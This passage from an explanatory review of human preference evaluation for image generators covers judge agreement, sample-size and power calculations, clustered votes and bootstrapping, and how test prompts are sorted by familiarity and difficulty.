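| Muse | win | no clear difference | no clear difference | loss |
| SDXL | win | no clear difference | loss | loss |
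| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | win | win | loss | loss |

On the prompts written for the study, this conflict disappeared, and Muse beat Imagen by all four methods.

The choice of prompts also changed which model came first. All three methods that rate images one at a time gave SDXL the highest average score on the collected prompts and Muse the highest on the purpose-written ones. However, SDXL's lead over Muse was large enough to be clear only on the five-point scale.

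The "unsure" answers may help explain why the methods disagreed about Imagen. In word marking on the collected prompts, they made up 44% of the ratings for Imagen, 41% for Muse, 20% for SDXL and 13% for Stable Diffusion 1.5, even though every model had the same prompts. On the five-point scale, the models' order by score was the exact reverse of their order by share of "unsure" answers. Part of Imagen's poor showing may therefore come from judges' hesitation rather than worse images. A side-by-side comparison is less exposed to this problem because the same judge sees both images at once, which is a reason to give it more weight here.

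### How much do judges agree?

The drawback is that judges agreed less when they compared images side by side. Wiles and colleagues measured this with Krippendorff's alpha, a standard statistic for agreement:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

The observed disagreement is how often two judges give different answers about the same item. The expected disagreement is how often they would do so if someone shuffled all the answers among the items. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If judges choose left and right equally often, the expected disagreement is 0.5. An alpha of 0.5 then means that two judges pick different images in a quarter of pairs.

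For the three methods that rate single images, alpha was above 0.5 in all but one case and reached 0.82 for word marking. For the side-by-side method, it ranged from 0.39 to 0.60 and was below 0.5 in six of the 12 comparisons, five of them on the collected prompts. Wiles and colleagues conclude that the side-by-side method seems less reliable with the same number of judges.

That is fair for a single vote, but it makes the method look worse than it is. Word marking combines many small answers from each judge and took about 30 seconds longer than a five-point rating, time that could have gone into extra side-by-side votes. Low agreement can also mean that two models are close in quality. On both sets of prompts, agreement was highest when judges compared Muse with Stable Diffusion 1.5, which Muse clearly beat.

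### Keeping only the "reliable" prompts

Some prompts are hard for people to judge. Someone who has never seen Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, can't tell whether a picture shows the right bottle, and people have different ideas of what "a futuristic sculpture" looks like. Wiles and colleagues therefore repeated their analysis with only the "reliable" prompts, those for which the judges' ratings of single images varied by less than half the maximum for every model and method. This left 531 of the collected prompts and 725 of the purpose-written ones.

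Agreement rose slightly. Average alpha for side-by-side comparisons went from 0.45 to 0.47 on the collected prompts. On the purpose-written prompts it went from 0.55 to 0.62 according to the detailed results, although the main text gives 0.49 and 0.54. When the team pooled all the reliable prompts, no two methods gave opposite results any more. But on the collected prompts alone, Imagen still beat SDXL and Stable Diffusion 1.5 in side-by-side comparisons and lost to both in word marking.

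The filter also changes what the study measures. The collected prompts with the most agreement averaged 54 characters, like "three men riding horses through a grassy field", while those with the most disagreement averaged 173. A model that is especially good at long prompts describing crowded scenes would lose much of its advantage. Wiles and colleagues acknowledge that the remaining prompts may be easier. Reporting results both with and without the filter is therefore safer.

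### Designers, artists and crowd workers

Expert judges often disagree. Zhu and colleagues recruited two groups of five designers with 4 to 10 years of experience and paid them about $90 an hour. For each criterion, a group compared images from four recent models on 80 prompts, with no ties allowed. All five designers picked the same image in 17% of pairs, four did in 36%, and the group split three to two in the other 47%. Random choices would have produced 6%, 31% and 63%. The designers clearly shared some standards, but in almost half the pairs, the result could have been reversed if one designer had chosen differently.

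Across all nine criteria, two designers agreed on 58% of pairs. In data the paper includes for comparison, two people ranking types of sushi agreed 57% of the time. Two crowd workers comparing images from four older generators agreed 65% of the time. The designers and crowd workers saw different images, and the older generators may have differed more from each other in quality, so these figures don't show whether designers agree less than crowd workers. Researchers would need both groups to judge the same pairs.

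Ma and colleagues used experts to select their other judges. Twenty professional artists compared 600 pairs of images, and applicants had to match the artists' verdict on at least 16 of 20 pairs chosen at random. Someone clicking randomly would pass about 0.6% of the time, so the test screens out careless people well, but it also screens out attentive people whose taste differs from the artists'. An applicant who agrees with the artists on 65% of pairs would pass only 12% of the time. The paper gives the artists' "convergence rate" as 80%. If that means that a typical artist sided with the majority on 80% of pairs, such an artist would fail the test more than a third of the time.

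Experts can also decide pairs that the judges' votes leave unsettled. In *TIT-Score*, an image that falls short of the 75% voting rule can still win with ten of the fifteen votes, and three senior experts decide the remaining pairs. In the earlier example, where each judge prefers A with probability 0.6, the ten-vote rule raises the share of pairs settled by votes from about 9% to about 44%. The preferences of three people can therefore determine more than half of the outcomes in a close contest.

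These studies provide little evidence about differences between countries. The ten designers in *TASTE* were spread over eight countries, too few per country to separate national taste from personal taste, and all the prompts were in English. A proper test would need many judges in each country looking at the same images.

The judges' age may matter too. About 89% of the judges Ma and colleagues hired were between 18 and 40, which the paper presents as an advantage because people of that age know current fashions. Such a sample may suit an advertiser, but it is a weakness in a score meant to represent human preference in general.

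### Careless judges and real disagreement

Low agreement can mean that judges are clicking carelessly or that they are looking carefully but prefer different things, and alpha can't distinguish between the two. Suppose half the judges always choose the more painterly image and the other half always choose the more photographic one. Two judges picked at random will disagree about half the time, so alpha will be close to 0, as it would be if everyone flipped coins. Attention checks and better pay wouldn't raise it, because these judges are already paying attention.

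Judges sometimes disagree only because some are stricter than others, a problem that side-by-side comparisons largely avoid. The designers in *TASTE* also flagged images containing things that didn't fit the brief. One designer reported a major fault in 3% of images and another in 26%, although most disagreements were about whether something was a minor fault or not a fault at all.

A common remedy for carelessness is to give less weight to judges who often disagree with the others. Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons*, developed a refined version of this idea. Their method gives each judge a quality score q between 0 and 1, and assumes that the judge makes an informed choice with probability q and otherwise flips a coin:

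chance of choosing A = q × p + (1 − q) × 0.5

Here p is the chance that an informed judge prefers A, calculated with the Bradley–Terry model. The method starts with rough estimates, works out how likely it is that each vote was informed, and uses those probabilities to update the judges' scores and the models' strengths. It repeats this until the estimates settle.

This makes sense if the problem is carelessness. But p is the same for every judge, so the method cannot represent an informed person who prefers B. It treats that person's votes as coin flips, and q falls towards 0. If 60 of 100 judges always prefer A and 40 always prefer B, A's win ratio is 0.60. Discarding the 40 as unreliable would raise it to 1. Aczel and colleagues disclose that two of them worked for Mabyduck, which sells this kind of evaluation, during the research.

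A better test is to show judges some of the pairs again a few days later, with the sides swapped. A careless judge will often contradict the earlier answer, while a judge with unusual taste will usually repeat it.

Zhu and colleagues checked whether their designers were split into camps with incompatible tastes by counting cycles, in which a majority prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Random votes would produce a cycle in about 21% of prompts, and the researchers argue that such camps would produce more. The designers' votes produced cycles in only 6% to 15% of prompts, so the researchers rule out such camps.

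That conclusion goes too far. If three of the five designers shared one taste and the other two shared another, the three would win every vote and there would be no cycles. In each group, one designer disagreed with the rest on most criteria. The count of cycles isn't enough to tell whether that person was careless or liked different designs.

When judges disagree because their tastes differ, more quality control can't remove the disagreement. Researchers can publish separate win ratios for groups of judges who tend to agree, but deciding whose taste should count is a value judgment.

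### Can software replace the judges?

How well model judges match people depends on the task. *GenArena* (Li, Qu et al., 2026) found that open models choosing between two images agreed with people 55% to 67% of the time on images generated from text and 73% to 87% on edits. Rankings based on many such choices can be more accurate than the individual choices because some of the errors cancel out. The ranking of image editors from these choices had a correlation of 0.86 with the ranking on LMArena, where people vote. The correlation was 0.36 when software scored each image separately.

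Zhu and colleagues tested nine automatic systems on graphic design, and the systems matched the majority vote of five designers in only 50% to 54% of pairs. A single designer matched the majority of the other four in about 60% of pairs, counting a two–two split as half a match. The paper reports 74% because it includes the designer's own vote in the majority. The systems were therefore closer to a human designer than the paper suggests, and they didn't include the strongest commercial models.

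## How many judgments does it take to tell a ratio from 0.5?

Even if people like two models equally, a win ratio rarely comes out at exactly 0.5, just as 100 coin tosses rarely give exactly 50 heads. The number of judgments it takes to rule out chance depends mainly on how strong the preference is. About 66 judgments are usually enough to detect a true ratio of 0.70, but a true ratio of 0.51 takes about 26,000. These figures assume that the judgments are independent, which they seldom are when several people judge the same pictures.

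### From one win ratio to a sample size

Suppose judges choose between two models 100 times, with no ties, and pick model A 60 times. The standard error measures how much this ratio would typically vary if researchers repeated the study with new judgments. For a win ratio p from n independent judgments,

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

Here the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4/100), or 0.049. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of 0.60, from 0.504 to 0.696. If researchers repeated the study many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true ratio, the one they would get with unlimited judgments.

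In a significance test, researchers assume the true ratio is 0.5 and work out how often chance alone would produce a result at least as far from 0.5 as theirs. This probability is the p-value, and by convention a result is significant if it is below 5%. For 60 wins out of 100, the usual approximation gives 4.6% and an exact calculation gives 5.7%. A result whose significance depends on which method is used is weak evidence either way.

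Power is the chance that a study will get a significant result when there is a real preference of a certain size. With 100 judgments, the ratio has to reach about 0.598 to be significant. If the true ratio is 0.60, power is only about 50%. If the true ratio is 0.55, power is about 17%, and studies that do find a significant lead for the better-liked model will report a ratio of about 0.60 or more, which is at least about twice as far from 0.5 as the true ratio.

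The same reasoning gives the number of judgments a study needs. Let d be the preference margin. Near an even split, the standard error is about 0.5/√n, and a result is significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors above 0.5. For a 90% chance of getting there, the true ratio has to be another 1.28 standard errors higher, because 90% of results fall above the point 1.28 standard errors below the true value. So

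d = (1.96 + 1.28) × 0.5/√n

and solving for n gives

n = (1.96 + 1.28)²/(4d²) ≈ 2.63/d²

The figure 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and 1.28 from the 90% power. For 80% power, 0.84 replaces 1.28.

| True win ratio | Margin | Judgments for 80% power | Judgments for 90% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.20 | 49 | 66 |
| 0.60 | 0.10 | 196 | 263 |
| 0.56 | 0.06 | 545 | 730 |
| 0.55 | 0.05 | 785 | 1,050 |
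| 0.52 | 0.02 | 4,900 | 6,600 |
| 0.51 | 0.01 | 19,600 | 26,300 |

Halving a win ratio's distance from 0.5 quadruples the number of judgments needed to detect the difference. *SceneSmith* (2026), a paper on generating 3D indoor scenes, collected 3,051 responses for 14 comparisons, an average of 218 each. That was enough to detect win ratios of 63% or more with 95% power, but detecting ratios of 53% to 55% would have taken 6 to 18 times as many responses.

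The formula counts only judgments that pick a winner. In the earlier example with 45 wins, 30 ties and 25 losses, the margin with ties dropped is 0.143, and detecting it takes about 129 judgments that aren't ties, or 184 in all. Putting the half-tie margin of 0.10 into the formula gives 263, which is too many because half-point scores make the ratio vary less. Multiplying the result by the share of judgments that aren't ties corrects this, and 263 × 0.7 is again 184. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, similarly notes that the standard error formula for wins and losses tends to give too high a value when scores can be fractions.

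### An inconclusive result doesn't show that models are equal

A ratio near 0.5 can mean that people have no preference or that the study was too small to find one. The confidence interval helps to distinguish these cases. *ATune* (2026), a paper on automatic photo retouching, reports that its edits got 50.5% of the votes against Claude Opus 5, with an interval from 46.8% to 54.2%, and describes the two as rated equal. Its edits got 54.3% against GPT-6 Astra, which the paper counts as a significant preference. The data therefore can't rule out a preference over Claude almost as large as the one over GPT-6 Astra.

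Researchers who want to show that two models are about equal should first decide how small a margin is too small to matter. If they choose 0.03, the whole interval has to lie between 0.47 and 0.53. Even if the observed ratio is exactly 0.5, that takes at least 1,067 independent judgments.

*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, by the independent researcher Wilson Lee, recommends a pilot study of 30 to 100 judgments to estimate the margin before committing to a full study. But a pilot that small can be too imprecise to set the size of the full study. In Lee's example, 50 judgments give a ratio of 0.56, with an interval from 0.42 to 0.70. The full study could therefore need fewer than 70 judgments or millions, and the other model might even be the preferred one. It is safer to plan for the smallest margin that would affect a decision, such as which model to release, and to use the pilot to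 find faults in the instructions. If the required number of judgments is out of reach, Lee rightly advises calling the comparison underpowered instead of treating the models as equivalent.

### How common are close contests?

Lee looked at 34 pairs of chatbots from Chatbot Arena, each with at least 200 votes after dropping ties. In six of them (17.6%), the ratio was within 0.10 of 0.5. The median margin among those six was 0.072, which takes about 506 judgments to detect with 90% power. The median margin across all 34 pairs was 0.321, which takes only 26 judgments to detect at the same power.

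With only 34 pairs, the 95% interval for the share (6 of 34) runs from about 8% to 34%. These pairs are also not typical of the comparisons that developers most care about. A laboratory testing a new version against the previous one is probably looking for a smaller difference than a site comparing strong chatbots with weak ones.

For images, Lee used Pick-a-Pic and found that 710 of 5,016 comparisons (14.2%) were within 0.10 of an even split. Each comparison was between two models on a single prompt and had at least ten votes. With ten votes, the standard error is up to 0.16, which is larger than the 0.10 margin. If people had no preference on any prompt, about a third of ten-vote comparisons would fall outside the margin, and if the true ratio were 0.80 everywhere, about 12% would fall inside it. The 14.2% shows that close votes occur with images too, but it is a poor estimate of how often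 two image models are nearly tied.

### Can better prompts or better allocation save judgments?

Lee also compared the Arena, where visitors write their own prompts, with MT-Bench, a fixed set of curated questions for chatbots. For the same pairs of models, results varied more from prompt to prompt in the Arena, with a median variance between prompts of 0.102, against 0.066 on MT-Bench. The Arena variance was typically about 1.5 times the MT-Bench variance. Lee concludes that curated questions give a clearer signal per judgment.

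Part of that gap comes from how the votes were distributed. Nearly every Arena prompt got a single vote, so the 0.102 combines differences between prompts with differences between judges, and the two can't be separated. MT-Bench has several votes per question, and Lee lists the variation within questions separately, at 0.015. Adding this to the MT-Bench figure gives 0.081 and shrinks the gap from a factor of 1.5 to about 1.26.

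The evidence on margins is also mixed. When Lee drew equally large samples of votes, differences were easier to detect on MT-Bench than in the Arena. But among the pairs with the most data, the median margin was smaller on MT-Bench (0.285) than in the Arena (0.321), and the share of near-ties was slightly higher, at three of 15 pairs. Curated prompts may well reduce the number of judgments needed, but these figures don't establish by how much, and the results apply to a narrower range of prompts.

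A study might also need fewer judgments if it concentrated them on the types of prompt that best separate the models. Lee proves a limit on this approach. If a study gives one type less than its share of the judgments, then in the worst case the whole difference between the models lies in that type, and the study is likely to miss it. Giving each type judgments in proportion to how common it is avoids this problem, and no other scheme can do much better in the worst case.

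Testing every type briefly and then concentrating on those with the largest margins can help if a few types account for most of the difference. When Lee tried this by replaying existing votes, it brought no average gain in the Arena and sometimes lowered power. On MT-Bench, it raised average power only from 6.7% to 8.1%.

The proof adds up squared margins, so a prompt type on which A wins strongly and one on which B wins strongly both count as signal, even if they cancel out to an overall win ratio of 0.5. Concentrating judgments on the types with the largest margins can show that the models differ, but the win ratio on those prompts is no longer the ratio for the original mix. To estimate that ratio, researchers have to keep judging every type and weight the results by how common each type is.

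### Why 600 votes can be worth 200

Six people judging the same two pictures don't provide six independent pieces of evidence about the models. If one picture shows a hand with seven fingers, most judges will vote against it, and the extra votes only confirm that this one picture is bad. Statisticians call judgments "clustered" when they share something, such as an image pair, a prompt or a judge.

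Let r be the correlation between two votes on the same pair. It is 0 if one vote doesn't help to predict another, and 1 if judges always agree. When m judges vote on a pair, the variance of their total is m single-vote variances, plus a contribution r times as large for each of the m(m − 1) ways to match one vote with another. That comes to m × (1 + (m − 1)r), where independent votes would give just m. The votes are therefore worth

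effective number = actual number / (1 + (m − 1)r)

With 100 pairs, six judges per pair and r = 0.4, the 600 votes are equivalent to 600/3, or 200, independent votes. They would be equivalent to 600 if r were 0, and to 100, one for each pair, if r were 1.

For forced choices, the correlation within pairs, r, is nearly the same as Krippendorff's alpha, as long as researchers record each vote by the model it favored. Wiles and colleagues found alphas between 0.39 and 0.60 for side-by-side comparisons of images, so an r of 0.4 is realistic. That is high compared with other fields. The guide *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* uses the same formula for trainees who share a hospital or a course, and gives a typical range of 0.01 to 0.10. But r can also be low for generative models. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language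 Models?* (2026), where people compared short stories, it was only 0.03.

High agreement is a good sign about the judges, but it means that each additional judge adds less information. With r = 0.4, the effective number of votes for 100 pairs can never exceed 100/0.4, or 250, however many people vote. Detecting a true ratio of 0.60 with 90% power requires 263 effective votes, so a study with 100 prompts and one image pair for each can't reach that power by hiring more judges. Spreading the 600 votes over 200 pairs raises the effective number to 333, and collecting one vote on each of 600 pairs raises it to 600.

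More prompts are therefore usually a better use of money than more votes per prompt. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) tested this with ratings of documents and found that rating n documents once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many twice. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that more responses per item, up to 100, can be the better choice, but it compares a model's responses with those of a pool of people. Some measures for that task depend on the whole spread of human answers to each item, which takes many answers to estimate. A win ratio is a plain average, so the formula above applies. One vote per pair leaves no way to measure agreement, so it is worth collecting a second vote on some of the pairs.

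The Rapidata study by Christodoulou and Kuhlmann-Jørgensen collected about 117,000 votes on general preference for each pair of models, using 282 prompts with 416 votes each. If those votes were independent, Stable Diffusion's 47.8% against Midjourney would be 15 standard errors from 0.5. If votes on the same prompt had a correlation of 0.1, they would be equivalent to only about 2,800 independent votes, and the result would be 2.3 standard errors from 0.5. With a correlation of 0.2, it would no longer be significant. Readers can't tell which case applies without a figure for agreement between votes on the same prompt.

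Lee found almost no clustering by prompt in Chatbot Arena. For any given pair of chatbots, more than 99.9% of prompts appeared only once, so m is 1 and the correction is 1 + 0 × r, which equals 1 whatever r is. Allowing for shared prompts left the median standard error unchanged. This result doesn't carry over to a study in which several judges see the same fixed set of pictures. Lee's check also doesn't account for visitors who vote many times and bring the same taste to every vote.

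When the number of votes per image pair varies, researchers can calculate the standard error directly from the data using Miller's formula. It starts with the ordinary squared standard error and adds a term for every two scores in the same cluster, which is positive when both scores are above average or both are below. On a reading test in which many questions share a passage, the corrected standard error was three times the ordinary one, so the answers were only as informative as about a ninth as many independent answers. If every image pair has the same number of votes, researchers can get practically the same result more easily by calculating each pair's win ratio and then the ordinary standard error of those ratios.

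### Judges are a sample too

A judge who loves saturated colors will favor a model that produces them on one prompt after another. Votes by the same judge are therefore correlated even when the prompts differ. Let s be that correlation and k the number of votes per judge. From a variance formula that Owen (2007), in *The pigeonhole bootstrap*, derived for data of this kind, it follows that

effective number = actual number / (1 + (m − 1)r + (k − 1)s)

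Even a small s can greatly reduce the effective number of votes. Suppose s is 0.05, which means that judges' personal win ratios typically differ from the average by about 0.11. If the same six people judge all 100 pairs in the earlier example, k is 100 and the 600 votes are equivalent to about 75 independent ones. If 60 people judge ten pairs each, the 600 votes are equivalent to about 174 independent ones.

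Most researchers use the bootstrap, which imitates repeating the study, instead of estimating r and s. To bootstrap by prompt, a computer draws prompts at random from the study's list, allowing repeats, until the new list is as long as the original. Each time a prompt is drawn, all its votes are included. The computer calculates the win ratio for the new list and repeats the process thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results is the confidence interval. *Panoptic Scene Program Diffusion Transformer* (2026), which describes an image generator, did this 10,000 times with 200 prompts and three votes on each pair. Bootstrapping by judge works the same way but draws judges instead of prompts.

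Zalewski, Munir and colleagues (2026), in *PromptPack*, bootstrapped by judge. PromptPack is an Nvidia tool that lets users mark which parts of a picture an image editor may change. The team added it to three editors, and 26 people made 2,304 judgments comparing edits with and without it. Because some people judged more pairs than others, the team calculated each person's preference rate and then averaged the rates, so that everyone counted equally. The last column below shows what the interval would have been if every vote had been independent.

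| Editor | Preference for PromptPack | Votes | Interval from resampling people | Interval for independent votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlowEdit FLUX | 87.2% | 769 | 83.9–90.4% | 84.8–89.6% |
| FLUX Kontext | 67.7% | 768 | 60.5–73.5% | 64.4–71.0% |
| FlowEdit SD3 | 54.7% | 767 | 50.6–59.0% | 51.2–58.2% |

For FLUX Kontext, the interval is about twice as wide as it would be for independent votes. Since precision grows with the square root of the sample size, those 768 votes give only about as much precision as 200 independent ones. PromptPack's lead there is large enough to distinguish from 0.5 even with the wider interval.

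The result for FlowEdit SD3 is less clear. Its interval just excludes 50%, but the team's significance test gave a p-value of 0.055. The team used Holm's correction, which makes it harder for results to count as significant when there are several tests, but this didn't cause the mismatch because the correction leaves the largest p-value in a set unchanged. The interval is based on averages, while the test ranks people by how far their own rate was from 50%. With 25 people and a borderline result, the two methods can easily lead to different conclusions, and Zalewski and colleagues sensibly describe the preference as a trend that isn't significant.

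The PromptPack intervals show how far the result might move if 26 new people judged the same edits, but not how far it might move with different pictures. *Video2World* (2026), a benchmark for programs that turn videos into interactive worlds, resampled the source videos but not the three raters, a limitation the paper acknowledges. *ATune* resampled both raters and photographs, which is necessary for a claim about people and photographs in general.

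Psychologists have argued about this for decades. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* (Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni, 2017) examines brain scans of people looking at stimuli such as faces or words. Researchers routinely treated the people as a sample but the stimuli as if no others existed. Correcting this showed that the usual analysis had inflated the test statistics by 50% to 200% in most of the datasets. The problem was worst with many participants and few stimuli, because adding people makes a result look more certain without adding stimuli. The same problem arises when many judges vote on a few dozen image pairs.

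Judges and prompts don't always both need to be treated as samples. If every judge sees different prompts, resampling judges is enough, because each judge's prompts come along with them. If each person votes only once, resampling prompts is enough. A shop comparing models on pictures of its 40 products can treat those products as fixed, because it only needs results for them. But if the same judges see the same prompts, and the results are used to claim that people prefer a model, the analysis needs to allow for variation in both.

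Owen's method for doing so arranges the votes in a table with a row for each prompt and a column for each judge. It draws rows and columns separately at random and keeps the votes where they cross. The resulting intervals tend to be slightly too wide. The statistician Peter McCullagh proved in 2000 that no bootstrap can get the variance exactly right for such data, but making an interval slightly too wide is a much smaller fault than ignoring clustering. The excess width is larger when each prompt or judge has only a few votes. For the 60 judges with ten votes each, Owen's formulas imply an interval about a quarter too wide. *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order* (2011) extends the method to more than two factors, so a study could also resample the random seeds.

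The alternative is a statistical model that estimates how much prompts and judges vary. *PLURAL* (2026), which compared chatbots' answers in several countries, used one with separate terms for participants and questions. Accounting for differences between judges can change a result. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?*, readers preferred GPT-5's stories to GPT-4o's in at least 99.9% of resamples when the analysis resampled only the story pairs. The preference was no longer significant once the analysis also allowed for differences between readers. With 140 votes, the study had 80% power to detect a lead of about 13 percentage points, without allowing for those differences. Detecting a difference between two such ratios, such as those for two groups of prompts, would have required a gap of about 18 points.

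Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, measured the same effect in simulations built on people's ratings of chatbot safety. With 5,000 ratings, keeping track of which person gave which rating raised one p-value from 0.019 to 0.045. This approach also requires enough judges to estimate how much people differ. In *Video2World*, the three raters all gave the same answer, counting ties, in only 31 of 81 comparisons, and three people are too few to show how a fourth would have voted.

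## How are prompts sorted into familiar and unfamiliar, simple and hard?

Researchers sort test prompts by familiarity (how closely a prompt resembles a model's training data) and difficulty (how hard it is to carry out correctly). Unfamiliar prompts are often harder, but not always. Green bagels, for example, are rare in photographs but probably easy to draw. Prompts about familiar things can also be hard. Compasses, boats and sunsets are all common, but the strongest image models usually fail at "a compass on a boat, with its needle pointing toward the setting sun", a test prompt from Hu, Bell and Zheng's *GenOlympiad* (2026).

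Some labels mix familiarity with difficulty. *OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a test of models that interpret images, uses several other models to flag unfamiliar objects. It labels an object "hard" if all of these models flag it and "simple" if only some do. Wider agreement among the models is evidence that an object is less familiar, so these labels partly describe how unfamiliar the objects are.

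### Three kinds of unfamiliar prompt

In-distribution (ID) prompts resemble a given model's training prompts, and out-of-distribution (OOD) prompts don't. Researchers have to state what kind of resemblance they mean, because a prompt can be new in one respect and familiar in another.

Some prompts combine familiar elements in a new way. Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) built the 800 prompts in *GenEval 2* by filling templates, mostly at random, from lists of 40 objects, 18 attributes, 9 relations and 6 numbers. One prompt is "a green bagel to the left of a metal flamingo". A large model's training data almost certainly includes bagels and flamingos, but probably not in this arrangement.

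Other prompts ask for something missing from the training data, such as a particular plant or, for an image editor, a type of edit. This is easy to check when the training set is small and has a list of categories. For models trained on huge collections from the web, Lin and colleagues argue, nobody can list the categories or verify that one is new. Even very rare things may be in the training data.

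A prompt can also be unfamiliar because it comes from a different source than the training captions. Stable Diffusion learned from "alt text", the captions that websites attach to pictures, which often don't describe the picture. In *A Picture is Worth a Thousand Words* (Segalis, Valevski and colleagues, 2023), the caption for one photo of a motorcycle names the motorcycle's model and then mentions bedroom furniture. A plain sentence describing a scene is unusual for an image generator trained on such captions. The researchers turned sets of captions into numerical vectors and measured the distance between the sets. The captions that their own software wrote were closer to ordinary descriptions of photos than alt text was.

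This kind of unfamiliarity can matter a lot. When Segalis and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion further on photos with the new captions, human raters judged that 48.1% of its images followed an ordinary description, up from 29.3%. Training on the same photos with the old captions raised the share only to 33.4%. The researchers credit the gain partly to the new captions being more detailed, so familiarity explains only some of it.

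### Unfamiliar to which model?

A win ratio compares two models, and a prompt that is OOD for one may be ID for the other. Suppose a team trains an editor on five types of edit, tests it on a sixth and calls those prompts OOD. The opposing model's training data may include thousands of examples of the sixth type. A win for the team's editor would then be impressive, but after a loss readers couldn't tell whether it handles new tasks badly or the other model just had more relevant training. On the five types it trained on, the team's editor may be the one with the advantage.

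Readers usually can't check whether a prompt is unfamiliar to a model, because most developers don't publish their training data. Lin and colleagues note that even many "open" models come with their parameters but not their data. When a team compares its own model with one of these, the label "out-of-distribution" (OOD) applies only to the team's model, and the same prompts may be familiar to the opponent.

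Labeling prompts as in-distribution (ID) or out-of-distribution (OOD) is most useful when a model is compared with the same model without the new training. Both versions share what the original model learned, so the labels can refer to the new training data alone. A prompt outside that data may still be familiar to both versions from their earlier training.

### Leaked prompts and near-duplicates

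Test prompts can also end up in the training data. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) uses "leakage" for any flaw in a test that gives a model information it shouldn't have, and "contamination" for the case in which test material appears in the training data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes a language model that answered one question from a benchmark and then wrote out the next four in order, reproducing even a typo. An image model produces no text that could reveal contamination in this way, so it is risky to assume that an opponent with unknown training data was not trained on the test prompts.

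Researchers who do have the training data can search it. *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026), a paper on image models that grade their own work, gives a good example of the procedure. The researchers started with captions of photographs, converted them to lower case, and removed punctuation, extra spaces and duplicates. None of the 117,574 remaining captions exactly matched a prompt in either of the two benchmarks, GenEval and DPG-Bench. They then measured partial overlap:

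overlap = words shared in the same order / words in the shorter text

They removed any caption with an overlap of at least 0.80 if both texts had at least five words. This removed 186 captions close to GenEval prompts and five close to DPG-Bench prompts, all of which the search for exact matches had missed.

The rule catches copies with a word added or removed. For example, "a brown dog and a cat" has an overlap of 1 with "a brown dog and a black cat". The caption "a brown dog and a black cat" shares five of seven words in order with the prompt "a black dog and a brown cat", an overlap of 0.71, so it stays in the training set. This is reasonable because the caption describes a different picture. But the rule misses paraphrases. "Two dogs next to a bench" and "a bench beside a pair of dogs" have an overlap of only 0.33.

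Training examples that nearly duplicate test prompts can noticeably raise a score. *Reconstruction Alignment Improves Unified Multimodal Models* (2025) reports that about 7,000 examples in BLIP3o-60k, a popular training set, nearly duplicate GenEval's templates. A model scored 84.95 on GenEval when trained on the full set and 80.88 when trained without those examples. The difference is larger than the 2% to 3% gains that many papers report on this benchmark, according to Kamath and colleagues. Some of the drop may come from less general practice with counting and colors, rather than from losing near-copies of the test.

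A test isn't out-of-distribution (OOD) in every sense just because a search finds no copies of its prompts in the training data. For *UniEvo-VL* (2026), researchers trained a model on prompts in GenEval's format, none of which matched GenEval's 553 test prompts. The test sentences were new to the model, but the type of task was very familiar. Calling such a test OOD without mentioning the familiar task type would be misleading.

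### Sorting by content

The simplest way to judge a prompt's difficulty is to count the things it asks for. Older benchmarks mostly sorted prompts by type of task. PartiPrompts has a "Basic" category, and GenEval has six categories: one object, two objects, counting, colors, position, and matching colors to objects. GenAI-Bench added verbs and whole scenes. DrawBench had a reputation for difficulty. In the caption study, human raters accepted only 15.6% of the images that the original Stable Diffusion made from DrawBench prompts, about half the share they accepted for ordinary descriptions.

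Kamath and colleagues replaced such categories with a count of "atoms". Each object, attribute, number or relation is one atom, so "three pink pigs" has three and "three pink pigs jumping over a sheep" has five. Their benchmark, GenEval 2, has 100 prompts for each atom count from three to ten. A prompt with many atoms can be hard even if each atom is easy. If a model gets each atom right 90% of the time, independently of the others, it gets everything right on 73% of three-atom prompts but only 35% of ten-atom prompts.

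Counting atoms doesn't fully measure a prompt's difficulty, because some atoms are harder than others. Human judges found that models had particular trouble with numbers, verbs and positions, so a prompt with three colors may be easier than one with a single difficult position. To account for this, *WeGenBench* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of Chinese and English prompts, adds a top level for difficult kinds of request.

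| Level | What the prompt contains | Share of general prompts |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | 1–2 concepts with no modifiers | 6.3% |
| L2 | 3–4 concepts, described simply | 12.0% |
| L3 | 5–6 concepts and 1–2 constraints, such as positions | 24.4% |
| L4 | 7 or more concepts and several constraints | 39.7% |
| L5 | Counterintuitive scenes, physical common sense, negation, complex interactions or intricate layouts | 17.6% |

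A short prompt such as "a street with no cars" could therefore go in L5. The benchmark has separate levels for drawing text, based on the text's length, how many pieces of text there are and where they have to go.

Even a careful rule based on content can't predict which prompts will be hard for a particular system. One group of prompts in *GenOlympiad* requires a calculation, such as drawing 23 dice that add up to 131. GPT-Image-2.5 satisfied every requirement on 6.5% of these prompts. When Hu and colleagues had a language model rewrite the prompts first, the figure rose to 55.8%. Much of the difficulty was in the arithmetic, which the language model could do in advance. On prompts about space and perspective, the score fell from 18.4% to 12.5% after rewriting.

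Public voting sites may not label prompts by difficulty. Arena, one such site, introduced seven categories after analyzing more than 4 million image prompts. The categories cover subjects and styles, such as portraits, 3D images and commercial design, and a prompt can belong to several. Readers can't tell from a model's rank in "Portraits" whether it does better on simple or hard portraits.

### Sorting by human rating

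People can rate a prompt's difficulty before any model has tried it, but their intuition may be a poor guide. Current models easily produce a photorealistic portrait that would take a painter a long time. They may still struggle to draw a compass needle pointing at the sun, which is trivial for a person.

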